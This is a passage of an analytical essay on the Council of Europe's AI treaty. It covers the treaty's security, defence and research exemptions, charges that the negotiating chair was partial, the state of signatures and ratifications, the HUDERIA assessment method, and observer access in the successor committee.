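The reference to democracy comes closest to adding something. But one of the December versions required respect for "democratic institutions and processes" in general, while the final text refers only to the state's own. As worded, this part of the proviso would not cover an intelligence service that used AI to interfere in another country's election, though other international law might.

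The proviso also offers less protection outside Europe. CINGO stressed that the United States, Canada and Japan are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. For them, "applicable" law therefore means the treaties they have accepted, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

People affected by an exempted activity keep their human rights but lose the Convention's safeguards for them, such as risk assessments and information with which to contest a decision. CINGO argued that there was no reason to exempt security from a treaty that created no new rights. A clause allowing necessary restrictions could have met the objection, which governments might raise, that secret services cannot disclose how they work.

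### Facial recognition used by police, intelligence and the army

Suppose a city police force, an intelligence service and an army all use the same facial recognition software, which compares camera images with a list of wanted people.

If the police use identification software to look for a robbery suspect, the whole Convention applies. The state owes a man wrongly identified by the software the same kinds of protection as a job applicant rejected by a ministry's hiring software. The Convention does not ban the software, but a state that finds this use incompatible with human rights must consider whether a ban is needed.

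If the intelligence service uses the software to follow a suspected foreign spy, the state need not apply the AI Convention. In a Council of Europe country, the surveillance must still be lawful and proportionate under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the AI Convention does not require the state to give the suspect information about the match or a way to contest it. If the service runs a search to help the police solve an ordinary robbery, the exemption does not apply.

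The army's use of the software to guard a base is a defence matter and falls outside the Convention. Human rights law still applies, as does the law of war in an armed conflict. It is less clear whether the Convention applies when soldiers use the software while helping police patrol a railway station, because it does not define "national defence" either.

The hardest case is a police search for a suspected terrorist. According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention covers police work against threats to public security only where national security is not at stake, but terrorism can threaten both. The Convention could therefore cover the use of police cameras in one search but not the use of the same cameras in the next. AlgorithmWatch's concern is justified here, although a police force's ordinary work is not exempt just because the force shares software with an intelligence service.

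### When research comes back under the Convention

Research caused less conflict. According to Hoxtell, civil society groups wanted duties to cover the whole life of an AI system, including early research, so that developers could not build harmful systems without scrutiny. Some also wanted compulsory assessments of the effects on human rights and democracy at the design stage, particularly for high-risk or public-sector systems. Governments feared that strict rules would stifle innovation and wanted the treaty to focus on the use of AI, where they thought the risks to rights materialised.

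Under the final text, research on an unreleased system can fall within the Convention if it involves testing. A public university that tests facial recognition on volunteers in a laboratory is probably exempt, but the Convention applies if it tests the system on passers-by at a station, because that could interfere with their privacy. For a company testing its own product, the state's duties would again depend on its declaration about the private sector.

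The research exemption also ends once developers make a system available for use. According to the Explanatory Report, the system should then "in principle" comply with the Convention, including in how they designed and developed it. Even before then, states should exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption prevents early checks and could lead to technologies that fail to comply with human rights "by default". This is overstated, because they quote the clause without its exception for testing. But checks may still come late. For example, a developer might train a facial recognition system on photographs collected without consent. The treaty does not make clear whether collecting them is one of the "similar activities" that end the exemption. If it is not, the Convention might apply only once the system is finished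 and harder to change.

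## The chair's defence and what the treaty has achieved since

Some critics blamed Schneider personally for the treaty's weaknesses. Before the last round of talks in March 2024, Euractiv reported that neither he nor the Council of Europe's secretariat had been neutral. Its unnamed sources said both had pushed the arguments of the United States and other observer states and put aside opposing arguments. Swissinfo repeated the charge and asked in a headline whether Schneider was "a US stooge".

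### The charge of partiality

Schneider called the accusation unfair. "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention," he told Swissinfo. He said he acted as a moderator and service provider and was not allowed to express an opinion. When in doubt, he would add another proposed amendment to a draft, even if he was sure it could not win a majority.

The published drafts partly support him. The December 2023 draft offered three versions of the scope article, one of which covered all companies, and it did not contain the American declaration clause. A chair trying to suppress the European position would probably not have published it as Option A. But the drafts show little about how he ran the meetings. His July 2023 draft is also weak evidence, because it lacked a general security exemption, which suited civil society but reportedly also suited the United States.

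There is more evidence against the secretariat than against Schneider. But the reports that it went along with the American clause on companies, and that it was under American pressure when it wrote the minutes on closed drafting, both come from anonymous sources in Euractiv, so they do not corroborate each other. The ICC's note supports only the claim that the committee never formally approved the closed group. Hoxtell also finds that the United States had disproportionate influence for a state without a vote, but cites Euractiv for this. Hoxtell links this influence to American expertise and political leverage rather than to favours from the chair.

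Schneider's own writing is better evidence of his sympathies. In a 2024 essay for the London policy institute Chatham House, he wrote that one of the biggest challenges had been "to manage the expectations of some European states and civil society actors" about regulating companies in important countries outside Europe. He also contrasted European "expectations" with "the realities in other countries". This wording seems to favour the American position, which he could as easily have called an expectation. But he published the essay after the talks had ended, so it doesn't show that he favoured one side while chairing them.

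According to Swissinfo, the Swiss delegation preferred the opt-in model, as the United States did. Schneider is deputy director of the Swiss communications office, so he chaired talks in which his own government wanted a particular result. That justifies scrutiny, but any delegate elected as chair would have come from a government with its own views. Swissinfo's article includes no reply from Schneider on this point.

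Euractiv also speculated that Switzerland wanted a diplomatic success because Alain Berset, a former Swiss interior minister, was a leading candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Berset declined to comment. Schneider said that he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that "he probably wouldn't even recognise me". This does not fully answer the speculation, since the Swiss government could have wanted a success whether or not the two men knew each other. Berset got the post in June 2024, but Swissinfo gives no evidence that his candidacy affected the talks.

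### The argument for a flexible treaty

Schneider's main defence concerns the result of the talks, and it has three steps:

1. A treaty designed only for Europe would not attract other states.
2. To attract them, the text had to leave each state free to apply it through its own legal system.
3. Wide membership is worth the loss of detail.

In the Chatham House essay, Schneider supports the claim about Europe by noting that European human rights law depends on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court in Strasbourg. Negotiators could not simply transfer that system to a global treaty. This is right, but it doesn't follow that other countries would refuse rules for companies.

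One of Schneider's own precedents suggests that many states would accept a treaty that covers the private sector. He cites the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and data protection, which he says provide for cooperation among around 100 states. The 1981 data protection convention applies to both the public and private sectors, and several Latin American and African states have joined it. The United States, Canada and Japan have not. A flexible clause on companies may therefore have been necessary to win over those three governments, but the precedent doesn't show that other countries needed it.

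Schneider defends the Convention's general wording with an analogy to engines. Countries have separate rules for machines, their operators, fuel and infrastructure rather than a single "engine law", and these rules vary with local attitudes to risk. He expects AI law to develop similarly, with the Convention supplying common principles and each country adding technical and legal standards.

The analogy is a good argument against a single detailed code for all AI, but a weaker one for leaving so much to each state, because Schneider also notes that rules for international air traffic vary much less between countries than rules for local roads. He says AI systems can cross borders almost instantly, which makes them more like aircraft than cars in this respect.

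Swissinfo used the committee's mandate to challenge the claim that wide membership is worth its drawbacks. Schneider told Swissinfo that the committee had been told to take a global approach, and that Europe would remain a "closed club" without the countries with the largest AI industries. Swissinfo replied that the terms of reference asked for "a global view of the subject" and consultation with international partners, not for as many signatures as possible. Schneider answered that the negotiating states wanted a global treaty, and that nobody had contradicted him when he wrote this on the committee's website.

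Swissinfo is right about the terms of reference, but the ministers' deputies gave the committee further instructions in June 2022, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces. The deputies asked for a treaty "focused on general common principles" that would also encourage innovation and let states outside the organisation take part. Schneider therefore had a mandate for general wording and for admitting non-member states. But the deputies also told the committee to base the treaty on the Council of Europe's human rights standards, and they did not tell him to maximise membership at the expense of those standards.

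Hoxtell's account is stronger evidence for Schneider's claim about what governments wanted than their silence about a website. It lists Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary, Romania and the European Commission as giving priority to wide membership. All eight governments had votes in the committee. The Americans and the chair did not have to impose this aim on Europe, although the Commission still wanted companies covered by default.

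### Signatures and ratifications

Twenty states and the European Union have signed the Convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose latest change, in June 2026, added Albania. Only the EU has ratified it. The Convention needs four more ratifications and will enter into force about three months after the last of these. Until then, its obligations do not bind anyone, although the Council of Europe already lists the EU as a Party.

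At least three of the remaining ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and its 27 countries are taking part through the EU, so in practice those three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members. Fifteen of them have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

The treaty has achieved less outside Europe. Schneider's essay names ten non-European states that were officially taking part by the end of the talks. Of these, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not. No non-European state that stayed out of the negotiations has signed, but the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can invite such states to join only after the treaty enters into force, so this is not yet a fair test of the treaty's appeal.

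The delay is not unusual. The cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications, including three by member states, and took more than two and a half years to enter into force. At a Council of Europe meeting in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel said they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). At the same meeting, Egypt and South Korea said they considered the Convention a valuable reference for their own policies.

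The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden. It remains a signatory, but GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a policy brief by Hoxtell, calls ratification under the Trump administration "highly unlikely". Swissinfo had reported before Trump's election, when the text was not yet final, that ratification would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate and that American lawmakers thought it improbable. Governments therefore weakened the rules on companies to keep the United States involved, although it would probably never be bound by those rules.

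Schneider told Swissinfo that he did not know whether the United States would even sign, but that its signature would send a strong signal and its involvement mattered to other countries. GPPi's brief warns that other states could also follow Washington in avoiding the treaty. That has not happened with signatures so far. Ten of the 21 signatories, including Canada and Japan, signed after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

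Ratification is a harder test of Schneider's argument, and so far only the EU has ratified. It had wanted companies covered by default and has declared that it will apply the full rules to them. Norway made the same choice when it signed, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The flexible clause may have won the signatures of the United States and the other governments that had backed the opt-in model, but none of them has ratified yet.

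### General principles without bans or new rights

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, published an assessment of the draft on 11 March 2024, three days before negotiators agreed the text. According to CAIDP's summary, the Supervisor was concerned about the treaty's scope, its lack of clarity and the absence of clear prohibitions.

The final text did not remove those concerns. For example, it requires states to have transparency and oversight rules suited to the context and risks, but does not specify which systems need them or what developers must disclose. It does not ban any use of AI, but requires states to assess whether a dangerous use calls for a ban or a moratorium. The Council of Europe presents this as the possibility of "red lines". States could already ban AI systems without the treaty, so it adds only a duty to consider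 doing so.

The Convention does not create new human rights. Schneider writes that the aim was to apply existing obligations to the problems raised by AI. Hoxtell thinks this may reduce the treaty's effect but could also make it easier to interpret, since courts can connect a new technology to a familiar right such as privacy. The European Court of Human Rights could also consult the Explanatory Report when deciding cases. This would most help people in Council of Europe countries, who can take a case to the Court, unlike people in Canada or Japan.

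In academic work published in December 2025, Stoyanova also stresses that states negotiated the treaty within the Council of Europe. This helps explain why the treaty contains so little about rights European states already protect elsewhere, but it also makes the treaty less complete on its own as a global standard.

Hoxtell's 2025 report judges the Convention on three criteria:

- **Robustness**, or whether it can survive political and technological change. Hoxtell thinks its general principles and technology-neutral wording help, but that governments' growing focus on competition and security has already weakened its political support.
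- **Effectiveness**, or whether it can achieve its aims. Hoxtell expects the treatment of companies and national security to limit this, along with uneven implementation.
- **Democracy**, or how inclusive, transparent and accountable it is. Hoxtell finds a mixed record, because observers could comment on drafts but not join the drafting, and few countries from the Global South took part.

Hoxtell's verdict on the treaty's robustness is more generous than the record so far justifies. Hoxtell counts the treaty's appeal to more states as a strength, but this depends on states ratifying it, while the concessions made to attract them are already in the text. Hoxtell calls the agreement "an impressive achievement" and thinks it could grow in influence as the cybercrime convention did. Hoxtell also warns that without major countries outside Europe it could become a purely European instrument, and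 considers this more likely than when negotiations began in 2022.

### Oversight and the HUDERIA method

Much depends on the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of member governments that will oversee the treaty. It will review how Parties carry out their obligations, make recommendations and hold public hearings. Schneider expects the Parties' periodic reports to make states more accountable and to help the treaty keep up with technology.

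The Conference doesn't exist yet, and the treaty leaves the Conference's rules of procedure to the governments that ratify. GPPi points out that the Convention has no clearly defined process for independent monitoring, and recommends published compliance reports, reviews of national implementation and a formal role for civil society. But stricter scrutiny could deter states that have yet to join, so the first governments to ratify will have to choose between rigour and wider membership, as the negotiators did. The EU, which gave way during the talks on how the treaty would apply to companies, will probably have much more influence over the Conference than it had over the negotiations.

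The Council of Europe has put some of the missing detail into HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It developed HUDERIA with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and published it in November 2024. For example, a public agency planning to buy software for welfare decisions could use the method to analyse the risks in that setting, consult the people affected, record its findings and plan how to reduce the harm. The agency could repeat the assessment as the system or its use changes.

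HUDERIA gives Schneider's argument some practical support, because it lets the Council of Europe add detail without renegotiating the treaty. A training course in June 2025 attracted 100 participants from 30 countries, according to Hoxtell. The Council of Europe is preparing guidance on responsibilities within AI projects and on public procurement. But no state has to use the method, and flexible use could produce uneven assessments. States that have not signed the Convention can use it too, so its popularity doesn't show that they intend to join.

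### Why critics want states to ratify

Several of the treaty's critics now want governments to ratify it. Rotenberg's CAIDP, which had objected to closed drafting and the treatment of companies, has campaigned for states to sign and ratify the treaty. It has also asked them to commit clearly to covering the private sector in full.

This is only a partial reversal. When CAIDP protested against its exclusion in January 2023, it also said it looked forward to a global treaty protecting fundamental rights. The clause it disliked lets any state choose to apply the full rules to companies when it ratifies, so CAIDP can still press each government for the coverage it could not get from the negotiators.

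In GPPi's brief, Hoxtell argues for ratification because the first Parties will design the Conference, and the EU could use this position to secure stronger reporting and better access for civil society. Hoxtell also fears that the Convention would become largely symbolic without active European support. Neither argument depends on the compromises having been good.

### Observers in the new committee

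The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), looks after the Convention until the Conference of the Parties exists. At its first meeting, in April 2026, CDNET elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Schneider as vice-chair.

Observers kept their place in plenary meetings but still have no vote. CDNET readmitted 24 organisations that had been observers at the CAI, and the draft report of the meeting lists a total of 34 admitted organisations. They include CAIDP, Homo Digitalis, Global Partners Digital and the Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch, so these groups did not lose their access over the protests of 2023. In its *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), the Council of Europe says it "welcomes and promotes the widest participation of civil society".

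Governments can also still keep individual groups out. Türkiye objected to observer status for the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the committee at first accepted the objection unanimously. The Netherlands had the case reopened the next day, but delegates could not agree whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers. They postponed that decision until 8 June, leaving the network out for at least seven more weeks.

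CDNET has not yet had to decide who may attend while states draft a treaty. It currently works mainly on studies and non-binding guidance, where openness carries less risk for governments. Its mandate also allows it to propose new standards, and its terms of reference do not guarantee observers a place in a drafting group if governments decide to negotiate another binding text.
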